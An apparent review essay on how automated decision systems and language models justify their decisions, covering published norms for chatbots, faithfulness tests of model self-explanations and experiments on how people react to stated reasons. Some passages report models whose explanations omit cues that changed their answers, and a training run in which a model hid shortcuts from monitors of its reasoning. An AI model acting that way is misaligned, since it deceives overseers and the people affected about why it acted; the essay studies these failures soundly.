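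Arguments based on observed facts are the strongest in this scheme, and bare assertions are the weakest. If the organisation runs out of sufficiently strong replies, the appeal succeeds. People can also argue that the organisation applied the wrong norm, approved someone just like them, or counted their adult children as dependants. The organisation does not have to reveal how its model works, so if it won the dialogue, it would show that the decision was defensible but not that the stated reasons produced it.

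Dignum and colleagues still need some specification. They say that the institution must draw up a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence before a computer can arbitrate. They add that people may contest the list too, and a program that works from it cannot settle that dispute.

Even a complete set of official norms may not contain the one that matters to the person affected. In France, the Parcoursup platform handles applications to undergraduate courses. According to Tajouri and colleagues, its designers defend it as compliant with the law that created it and with data protection rules. Rejected applicants mostly do not dispute this, but appeal to the social norm that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. A tool that cited only legal norms would not address their objection.

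### What a learned reward leaves out

Because writing out norms by hand is laborious, many researchers now train moral agents by *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions to earn as much reward as possible over time. Engineers can reward good conduct and penalise bad conduct without stating any norm in words.

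Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, warn that an agent trained on people's feedback can offer no real justification beyond saying that it maximised its reward. They draw on philosophy to argue that justifying an overall verdict, such as that an action was right, requires citing the particular reasons for and against the action. Explaining why those considerations count as reasons requires a moral theory.

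One example is someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The danger to the child explains why the rescue was right. The promise still counts as a reason against the rescue, which explains why the rescuer should apologise to the friend. An agent that received only a total reward for the rescue would have no record of the promise. People can agree about the rescue without agreeing on why the child's danger matters. Possible answers include the bad consequences of a death and respect for the child's dignity.

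The driver's table lists a weight for each norm, which supplies the particular reasons for a decision but not the deeper ones, such as why a life should count for 100. The particular reasons are often enough for a single decision, but a person who disputes the weights will want the deeper reasons too.

Knoks and Slavkovik hold that justification also depends on motivating reasons. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes does not respond fittingly, however much good the money does. On this view, a good record is not enough to justify an agent's conduct if the agent was following an irrelevant cue.

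Knoks and Slavkovik apply these ideas to existing designs, including a program that Noothigattu and colleagues taught to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The program learned one policy for scoring points and another from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and a third component switched between them. The rewards behind the second policy mixed ordinary success in the game with penalties for eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling that policy moral.

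They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward for each value, so the agent can at least distinguish between different moral reasons. But the design ranks the values in a fixed order, while the importance of a promise and of someone's welfare can vary with the situation. The shopping robot's fixed priorities have the same weakness. Always putting avoiding theft above helping the owner works when the owner wants a watch, but would be hard to defend if the owner urgently needed medicine and had no other way to get it.

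### Norms written for language models

The developers of large chatbots also use reinforcement learning, but they state many of their norms in ordinary prose. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a "Model Spec" for the models behind ChatGPT. Both companies revise these documents.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons. For most other matters it relies more on judgment than on strict rules, and it gives Anthropic's reasons for the conduct the company wants. It says that Claude should be open about declining a request rather than secretly give a worse answer, but does not always have to explain why it declines. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help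 with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then the user's. Under its February 2025 version, the model should decline politely and directly, usually in one sentence, without assuming that the user has bad intentions. A refusal this short avoids lecturing users but leaves little room for a justification they could contest.

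Under either document, therefore, users should be able to tell when they have been refused, but they cannot count on a full statement of the reasons. This helps them somewhat in finding another source of information, but less in showing that the refusal was a mistake.

Developers use these norms in training in several ways. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write example conversations for training and to rank possible answers by how well they fit the text. OpenAI first presented the Model Spec as a guide for its researchers and for the people who rate models' answers. In a method it calls deliberative alignment, OpenAI also trains models on examples of reasoning that refer to its safety rules. A model writes these examples with the rules in its prompt. Engineers then remove the rules from the prompts and train on the examples, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules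 without being shown them.

When a developer publishes the document that sets out a chatbot's norms, users can check whether a norm the chatbot cites is really in it. Researchers can send the model thousands of requests and see whether its answers fit the text, and critics can dispute the norms themselves. This comes close to the design publicity that Loi and colleagues recommend, although readers cannot tell from the documents alone how well the models perform.

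It is much harder to check whether a particular norm produced a particular refusal. In the shopping robot, the rule against stealing is part of the calculation that selects a plan. A constitution affects a language model only through training, which changes billions of parameters. The model can then quote a rule that had no influence on its answer, so experiments are needed to test whether its stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. A constitution that relies on judgment also permits many different answers to the same request, so an answer's consistency with the text is weak evidence that the text explains it.

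### Four principles for showing justifications to people

Kolářová and Schmude start from the people who receive a justification instead of the system that generates it. They propose that a justification for decision subjects should have four qualities:

- *Normative*: it describes the norms, values and intentions behind the system, not only its technical features.
- *Argumentative*: it includes the points of view of different stakeholders, so that readers can deliberate.
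- *Challengeable*: it invites readers to reflect and object, and does not present itself as the final authority.
- *Relational*: it suits the relationship between the organisation giving the justification and the person receiving it.

The shopping robot meets the normative principle, and people can ask it about alternatives. But it never presents a case against its own rules, and it gives everyone the same answers. Dignum and colleagues' formal dialogue does better on argument and challenge, because the applicant's objections determine what the organisation has to defend next.

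To illustrate the principles, Kolářová and Schmude designed two information sheets about a system that Austria's employment service had planned to use for rating job-seekers' prospects. One sheet sets out arguments on both sides of the question of whether wrong classifications can harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the service gave for the system's development.

The sheet with arguments on both sides gives a job-seeker material for an objection. The list of principles contains only what the institution said about itself, so it is less argumentative than Kolářová and Schmude suggest. They propose adding another sheet on whether the system meets those principles in practice, which would make the list far more useful. They acknowledge that an organisation can tailor a justification to please its readers while the system discriminates, and that people more readily accept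 information that confirms their views. For both reasons, they want factual explanations to accompany justifications.

They did not test the sheets on job-seekers, but they point to a project in which Lee and colleagues worked with the people affected to design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Participants could choose how much weight to give factors such as recipients' income, their access to food and the travel time. In the driver's case, pedestrians and patients would help set the weights before anyone had to justify driving on the pavement.

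## Tests of the reasons language models give

A language model can produce a justification for almost any decision, because it generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. If it has rejected a job applicant and the employer asks why, the likely continuation is a reason for rejecting people, such as too little experience. If the employer alters the transcript so that the model seems to have accepted the same applicant, the likely continuation is a reason for accepting. Unlike the shopping robot, the model has no record of most of the computation behind its answer, so it cannot look up how it decided.

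Researchers call a model's account of its own answer a *self-explanation*. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and that models tend to agree with their users. Both make self-explanations more convincing without making them more accurate. A good justification is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its decision, since the model would probably have written one anyway.

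Nobody can directly observe which considerations produced a model's answer, so researchers use indirect tests of its behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Hidden cues

In an influential early test published in 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors put cues into prompts to push models towards particular answers, and found that the models' explanations left the cues out. A cue might be "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the model switches to A and its explanation covers only the merits of A, the explanation omits something that changed the answer. Similarly, a recruiter who mentions that the boss likes a certain candidate might change a model's recommendation and get back a paragraph about the candidate's qualifications.

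Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported the same failure in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These results showed that explanations can omit real influences, but the method has become less useful for measuring how often they do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that hidden cues sway newer models less and less, which leaves little to measure. Some of these tests also count only the cases in which the cue changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every cue, whether or not it mattered, would get a perfect score.

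### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues designed a test that needs no trick. If an explanation is faithful, someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. The test has five steps:

1. Give a model a case, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Pick a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differs in at most two features.
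3. Show a second model the original case and answer, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to the similar case.
4. Ask for the prediction again, this time showing the explanation as well.
5. Give the similar case to the first model and check both predictions.

One case was a moral dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. In the similar case, the men and women swapped places. Anyone who believed the explanation would predict that GPT-5.2 would go straight again, but it chose to swerve and hit the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

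Reluctance to intervene is a respectable moral principle, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 had applied it. A preference for sparing women would fit both answers, but the explanation did not mention one. As with Sam's loan, the problem appears only when someone compares decisions. The two answers do not prove that GPT-5.2 had such a preference, because a model with no preference between two options might choose differently each time. Running both versions many times would show whether it consistently spared the women.

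Mayne and colleagues measured how much the explanations helped by comparing the accuracy of the predictions with and without them:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain would be 33%, or 10 of a possible 30 points. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Explanations helped for every model tested, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

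These gains do not depend mainly on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (a series of related models) that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 family. Another model's explanation was therefore almost as useful as the model's own. The model's own explanation was still better in all five families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

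The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where an explanation has to appeal to norms, not just medical facts. Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates, while the leading ones were mostly between 6% and 8%.

Mayne and colleagues checked whether misleading explanations tended to conceal social bias. In a task about predicting people's incomes, such explanations were no more common when the similar case changed a person's race, sex or age, but were more common when it changed education or occupation. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts. That is encouraging, but because the finding is about averages, it doesn't show that race played no part in a particular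 applicant's rejection.

### Asking for an edit that would change the decision

In another test, the model writes a counterfactual explanation and the tester checks it. Suppose a model rejects Maria, a job applicant with two years of experience. The tester tells the model to change her application as little as possible so that it would accept her, and the model changes two years to five. The tester then submits the edited application to the same model as a new case. If the model accepts it, the extra experience does make a difference. If the model rejects it too, the model was wrong about what would change its decision.

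A model can pass this test without revealing every factor that affected its decision. It might also have accepted Maria if she had had a man's name, but it doesn't have to choose that edit, just as Kenji's employer doesn't have to tell him about race.

A failed test can also be misleading, because a request may be denied for several reasons at once. If Maria was rejected both for inexperience and for lacking a required certificate, five years of experience alone will not get her the job. Each reason fails the test on its own, and if she acts on only one she will be rejected again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines explanations of denied requests, including cases like this, finds that explanations fail in this way even when the rules are completely open to inspection. A useful answer would have to list every requirement Maria does not meet. Readers may not notice when something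 is missing. The paper cites research by Zhao and colleagues in which judges did little better than chance at detecting incomplete justifications.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran the edit test on ten openly available models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and how the meanings of two sentences were related. The share of edits that changed the model's decision rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would succeed about 38 points more often than one with 8 billion.

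Mayne and colleagues found that performance improved steadily with size in one family of open models, but they found no clear trend among the leading companies' models. Size probably matters most among weaker models, which have more room to improve. Some of the improvement may reflect better editing. Without knowing anything about a model, a good writer can change "dreadful" to "delightful" in a film review and expect the model to change its verdict. Testing edits written by a different model, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations, would help separate editing skill from self-knowledge.

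Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the main reasons for a decision before editing the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as relevant, but they changed the decision less often. The explanations therefore looked more sensible to people but described the models' decisions less accurately.

### Whether such tests suit language models

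Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that many faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They object mainly to tests that delete or alter parts of the input and check whether the answer changes, and they give several reasons:

- A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
- Removing a comma can change an answer, so the tester may be measuring sensitivity to wording.
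- A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still judge a text positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling.
- Artificially altered text may make a model refuse to answer, or may contain patterns that it can exploit to pass the test.

These objections apply more strongly to the edit test than to the prediction test, which Herrewijnen and colleagues set aside in a footnote. Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial text by taking similar cases from real data. Chance affects their results, so they ran two of the models repeatedly to measure its effect. A predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have gained 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other. The gain from the explanations was about 35% for both, so chance accounts for only part of the shortfall.

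Sensitivity to wording is also a weaker objection to tests of decisions about people. If removing a comma from Maria's application would reverse her rejection, a letter that cites only her inexperience is seriously incomplete. Testers should use several wordings to find out whether the fact or the phrasing made the difference, but they would learn something about the decision either way.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful at all, because models have no access to the processes that generate their answers. The small advantage of self-explanations over outsiders' explanations counts against the strongest version of this claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations partly by whether they help people make good decisions, and treating them as arguments for a person to evaluate, much as Muralidharan and Savulescu do. But they also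 write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so their proposal still needs a way to measure faithfulness. Repeated tests on natural cases seem the best available.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Even if a model's stated reasons perfectly predicted its decisions, they might not be the reasons people would give. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared the grounds that people and models give for moral verdicts. They selected 500 short cases from an existing set of moral questions, 100 from each of five areas, including everyday wrongdoing, excuses for not doing a duty, and claims about what people deserve. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open ones. For three of the areas, people and models also chose their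 grounds from the same fixed lists.

The three leading models agreed with the majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, and the open models in 78.5% to 85.9%. Agreement on the grounds was lower. Where respondents could choose several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one person chose harm and disrespect and another chose harm and dishonesty, the overlap would be 0.33. For the other questions, the table gives the share of pairs that chose the same answer.

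| Grounds compared | People with each other | People with models | Leading models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles in duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Type of fault in an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason for a claim about desert | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Machidon and colleagues stress that the leading models agree with each other much more than people agree with models. The fairer comparison is between how well people agree with models and how well they agree with each other, and that gap is modest. For everyday wrongdoing, the overlap is 0.35 between people and models and 0.42 between people, so much of the disagreement would remain even if the models chose their grounds as people do.

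The stronger evidence is that the models differ from people in consistent ways. In one case, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9% of the time, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping, the principle people chose most often in these cases, much less than people did.

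Such differences can matter when someone contests a decision or a new case comes up. Suppose the driver had borrowed the car. People could still reject the excuse as irrelevant to the toll. The models might still reject it too, but they would need a different reason, because borrowing a car is not wrong.

The study used only five human judges, from broadly similar Central European backgrounds, and one style of prompt. The researchers also compared stated reasons without testing whether those reasons produced the verdicts. A model could choose the same principles from a list as people do and still decide on another basis, as GPT-5.2 may have done when it cited the principle of not intervening.

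### Rewarding reasons that sound right

A developer might try to improve a model's justifications by rewarding the ones that people find acceptable. Suppose raters mark down a hiring model whenever its explanation mentions an applicant's age. The model can avoid the penalty either by ignoring age or by using it without mentioning it. Raters who see only the explanation cannot tell which it did, so they reward both equally. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for citing its published norms could learn to cite them without using them.

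*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally created a similar incentive. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well on a task without properly doing it) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

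Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including that features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common during the run. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen fewer signs of shortcuts while the model was probably taking more of them. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

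The incident shows that pressure on a model's stated reasons can change what it writes without improving its behavior. This matters for the justifications chatbots give users, because developers routinely train models on people's ratings of their answers. When raters prefer a refusal that comes with a considerate, principled explanation, they reward the explanation whether or not it reflects what led to the refusal.

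Google's figures do not measure how often users receive false justifications. The penalty applied to the reasoning a model writes before answering, not to an explanation addressed to a user. The run was small, was not part of any production model, and concerned shortcuts in tasks rather than refusals or decisions about people. The figures also do not show that the model meant to hide anything, since training can make certain words rarer even if the model has no such aim.

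Ordinary training may even make a model's stated reasons more faithful. Mayne and colleagues applied their prediction test to versions of an open model, Olmo 3, saved at different points in its training, and the results suggested that faithfulness may increase during the later stages. Whether training teaches a model to hide its reasons probably depends on what the developer rewards. A penalty for mentioning a bad reason gives the model a direct incentive to leave it out, while a reward for general helpfulness does not.

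### Rewarding reasons that match the decision

Developers can instead reward a model for disclosing what changed its answer, even if the reason is embarrassing. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this with two small models, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model, when asked why, answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, and suppose that the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Because the word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. The model earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

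The researchers scored each model by the correlation between whether an insertion changed its answer and whether the model mentioned that insertion. A score of 1 means the model mentioned exactly the insertions that changed its answers, and 0 means its mentions were unrelated to them. Half the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model could not score well by mentioning all of them or none. Training with the reward raised the scores from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the models left out insertions that changed their answers as often as they mentioned ones that didn't, those scores would mean that Llama was right about 77% of the time and Qwen about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

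Cheah and colleagues also trained the models on labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned this about as well, scoring 0.537 and 0.552. But when explaining their decisions in their own words, they still failed to mention the influences they had learned to detect, and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected them. A developer who wants honest explanations therefore has to train a model to give them, because a model that can detect an influence will not necessarily disclose it.

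The reward also has weaknesses. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered before training and did not check again as the models changed, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old labels rather than from better disclosure. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives readers less to evaluate.

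Training models to disclose one kind of influence did little to make them disclose another. When Cheah and colleagues trained Llama on inserted words and tested it on hints about what someone else believed, it scored only 0.178. Qwen showed no transfer, and neither model showed any in the other direction. So a developer would have to anticipate which influences matter. Training a hiring model to disclose the effect of a recruiter's hint might not make it disclose the effect of an applicant's name.

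Developers also have no set of explanations known to be faithful on which to train a model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by finding an influential word in each input and building an explanation around it. The paper calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because they are only more likely to pass a faithfulness test than the models' original explanations. A model trained on them learns to pass that test, so a developer would need a different test to tell whether its explanations had become more faithful.

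## Experiments on how people respond to the reasons given

Developers and institutions have an incentive to give whatever reasons people will accept, so it matters what makes people accept them. Researchers mostly study this with *vignettes*, short descriptions of a fictional decision. They randomly vary one part of the description, such as the reason given, and compare people's ratings of fairness or trust. Because the variation is random, they can attribute a difference in average ratings to the part they varied, but the ratings do not measure whether the decision was right.

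### Naming the norm that an action upheld

Most of these studies compare an explanation with no explanation. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* instead compares explanations with justifications that name the norms and values an action upheld. In its three experiments, with a total of 3,596 people, a robot faces two conflicting norms and breaks one to uphold the other, so some people will disapprove whichever norm it breaks.

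Suppose a care robot has promised to keep a patient's secret, but tells a nurse that the patient has stopped taking heart medicine. The robot could explain that it told the nurse because the patient had missed three doses. It could also justify telling the nurse by saying that protecting a life matters more than keeping a secret. Both statements might be true, but the patient would learn which norm the robot put first only from the justification.

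Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust in the robot more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for breaking a norm while also crediting it with the general competence to make decisions they can trust.

In a related finding, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) reported that people's trust in a robot recovered in every respect measured when it explained an error, but only their belief in its ability recovered when it explained a choice. That makes sense if people who object to a robot's priorities want it to defend those priorities and not just describe how it acted.

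The experiments on justification give good evidence that people respond to the norms in a stated reason, not just to hearing a reason. They do not show that the extra trust is warranted. It would be warranted for the shopping robot, which acts on the rules it cites, but a language model might produce the same sentence about protecting a life without having weighed the two norms.

### Reasons in official letters

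In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) studied decisions by public authorities. They recruited 4,250 people from an online panel, with quotas to match the German population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people, in random order: an asylum seeker in Cologne who wanted to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a graduate in business psychology who had applied for a master's course in psychology.

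Each case ended with the authority's decision. Half of the participants read letters with a human signature, and the other half read letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also assigned each person to one of five kinds of letter. In the daycare case, they were as follows:

- *No reason*: the letter says only that the authority cannot offer a place.
- *Empty reason*: it adds that the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations".
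- *Abstract rule*: it says that allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres, so that children get care close to home and from the date their parents want.
- *Counterfactual reason*: it gives the rule and says that the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.
- *Causal reason*: it gives the rule and says that the centres she chose have no free places.

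Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added compared with a letter that gave no reason, across all three cases.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
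| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings more than twice as much as the abstract rule did. They also raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human decisions. With no reason, people rated a human decision 0.58 points fairer than an automated one. The gap was about 0.19 points with a causal reason and about 0.21 with a counterfactual one.

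The gap narrowed more in some cases than in others. For university admission it almost disappeared, falling to 0.06 points with a causal reason and 0.08 with a counterfactual one. For daycare it fell from 0.63 to 0.26 with a causal reason and 0.36 with a counterfactual one. In the refugee case, differences of 0.18 and 0.22 remained. Henning and Langenbach say that individual reasons effectively closed this gap because the differences were not statistically significant. But they are about as large as the average across all three cases, so it is safer to say that the gap narrowed.

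The most worrying result is that even the empty reason helped. It told people nothing about the decision, since every authority has to follow the applicable regulations, yet it produced almost half the benefit of a causal reason when a human had decided and about a quarter when a machine had. In the university case with a human signature, it did as well as the individual reasons and better than the abstract rule. Henning and Langenbach suggest that people may have found that rule too long, though they could not test this with their design. They also note that public agencies can gain in perceived fairness from very simple reasons that are easy to automate. An agency that cared only about its ratings could use this finding to justify adding an empty sentence to every refusal.

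The abstract rule for daycare gives the purpose of the policy, so it comes closer to an overall justification than anything else in the letters. On average, abstract rules did no better than the empty sentence when a human had made the decision. People seem to have cared more about how the rule applied to the applicant. However, every letter with an individual reason also included the rule, so the experiment did not test the individual facts alone.

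Participants also rated letters addressed to strangers, and the reasons were easy to accept, since few people would dispute that a full daycare centre has to turn children away. Henning and Langenbach leave open whether the results would hold for decisions that require discretion or rely on correlations, as credit scores do.

### When the result matters more than the explanation

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion about explanations in *AI Resource Allocation*. They ran a simulated allocation with 929 German adults, presenting it as a test of a planned AI system. Participants chose a username, waited while 40 other people appeared to join, and gave their preferences for work tasks, working hours, a garden plot and a kindergarten place. The other people did not exist, and the researchers decided at random who would get what they had asked for. Each participant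 got their preferred option in two of the four rounds.

Before announcing each result, the researchers showed participants one of three screens. The first contained no explanation. The second had a short explanation that the AI weighed factors such as experience and preferred working style against the available places. The third had a longer description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's supposed preferences. Each person saw the same type of screen in all four rounds.

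Getting the preferred option had a large effect on people's ratings. On a five-point scale, it raised ratings of the result's fairness by 1.44 points, the procedure's fairness by 0.83, acceptance by 0.69 and trust by 0.65, even though the procedure was the same. People also gave somewhat higher ratings when they regarded the task as mechanical rather than human.

The type of screen made no clear difference. Esch and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. These favoured no overall effect of transparency by roughly 300 to 1 or more on every measure. The ratios depend on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible in advance, and a model that allows for very large effects fares poorly in this comparison if the true effect is small. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence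 against a small one.

Transparency also made some difference in combination with other factors. Among people who did not get what they wanted, whether they saw the task as mechanical had the most effect on how fair they found the result when they had seen the technical screen. That screen showed a neural network, which may have reminded people who thought the task needed a human that a machine was doing it.

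### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference probably comes from what the explanations contained. Esch and colleagues' short screen resembles Henning and Langenbach's abstract rule, which had only a modest effect. The screen listed the factors behind all the allocations but not why a particular person had missed out, since people saw it before they knew the result. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that they explained how the system made decisions and not why it made them. Their study is therefore not evidence against giving individual reasons, which had the largest effects in the German letters.

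The designs also differed in what participants could compare. Those in the simulation experienced both good and bad results but saw only one type of explanation. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), had already found that such comparisons matter. In three laboratory and online studies, they described automated decisions that went against someone, including a refused loan, a frozen bank account and a passenger moved off an overbooked flight. They tested four styles of explanation, such as a list of influential inputs and a comparison with similar past cases. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the situations hid any effect of the explanation.

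This cannot be the full explanation, because Henning and Langenbach also showed each person only one kind of letter and still found clear differences. But they did not vary whether the applicant succeeded, so they could not compare the effects of a reason and a good result. In their study, a causal reason for an automated decision changed ratings by about a fifth of the scale. In the other study, getting the preferred option changed ratings of the procedure by about a fifth of the scale and ratings of the result by more than a third. So a good individual reason may matter about as much as the result when people judge a procedure, but the participants and questions differed too much for this comparison to be more than suggestive.

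Even the abstract rule and the empty sentence raised ratings in the letters, while the short screen had no measurable effect in the simulation. People may be more easily satisfied by a reason given to someone else than by a reason for a result they themselves dislike. Testing this would require giving the same individual reasons to people who had actually lost something.

Other research suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on the situation. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen compared a refused visa with a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and some of the trust extended to the human official involved, but the effects were not consistent across cases. The systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes research in which explaining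 a result could make an algorithm seem fairer or less fair, depending on the context.

### Explanations, appeals and having a say

People may also judge a decision by what they can do about it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described a fictional loan procedure to 267 people. Some descriptions included an explanation, some included human oversight, and some gave applicants a right to contest the decision. The loan was for either a holiday or a home.

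Explanations improved people's view of the information that applicants received, and the right to contest improved their view of the procedure. Both views contributed to how fair they thought the process was overall. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight or the loan's purpose affected either view, although a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

This suggests that a good explanation does not make up for having no way to appeal. But even with a right to contest the decision, participants tended to give poor ratings to applicants' opportunity to express their views and influence the result. In an exploratory analysis, human oversight seemed to make the process look less consistent and more open to bias. People also wanted the bank both to consider personal circumstances and to treat everyone by the same standard, the same conflict as in Tajouri and colleagues'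 dialogues about illness and the 45% debt limit.

Participants only read about the right to contest, so the study cannot show whether an appeal would have helped them. A bank could get the same approval with an appeals process that almost never changed a decision. A fuller test would let people appeal decisions the researchers knew to be right or wrong, and measure how many of the wrong ones they got reversed.

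People can also have a say before an algorithm makes any decisions. In the food-donation project that Kolářová and Schmude cite, Lee and colleagues asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to help set the algorithm's priorities. The researchers reported that taking part improved people's view of the procedure and made them more aware of how the algorithm worked. The process also revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation's own staff had been making decisions.

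Unlike adding a sentence to a letter, participation can change the decisions as well as people's feelings about them. But Lee and colleagues studied people who had chosen to take part, and did not randomly assign others to receive the same algorithm without having a say. Their project therefore cannot separate the effect of having influence from the effect of spending time learning about the system. It also cannot show how someone who had no part in setting the priorities would react to a refusal.

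### Court rulings and the intention to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested whether explanations make people less likely to challenge a decision (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, November 2026). They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

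On a seven-point scale, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when the process was explained and 4.33 when the recommendation was explained. Even then, people were on average still slightly inclined to appeal.

Explaining how the AI worked in general was almost as effective as explaining the particular recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Esch and colleagues, in which general explanations did not increase trust even after a bad result. People may be more eager for any kind of explanation after a court ruling than after the allocation of a garden plot. Participants in the simulation also knew that the system was only a test. Either difference could matter, but neither study can show whether it does.

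The Dublin researchers attribute the extra trust mainly to people feeling respected, which in their analysis accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that a court respects people's need to understand the decision. This may also be why an empty reason worked in the German letters. But the Dublin researchers did not randomly vary how respected people felt, so the percentages are weaker evidence of causation than the difference in trust between the groups with and without explanations.

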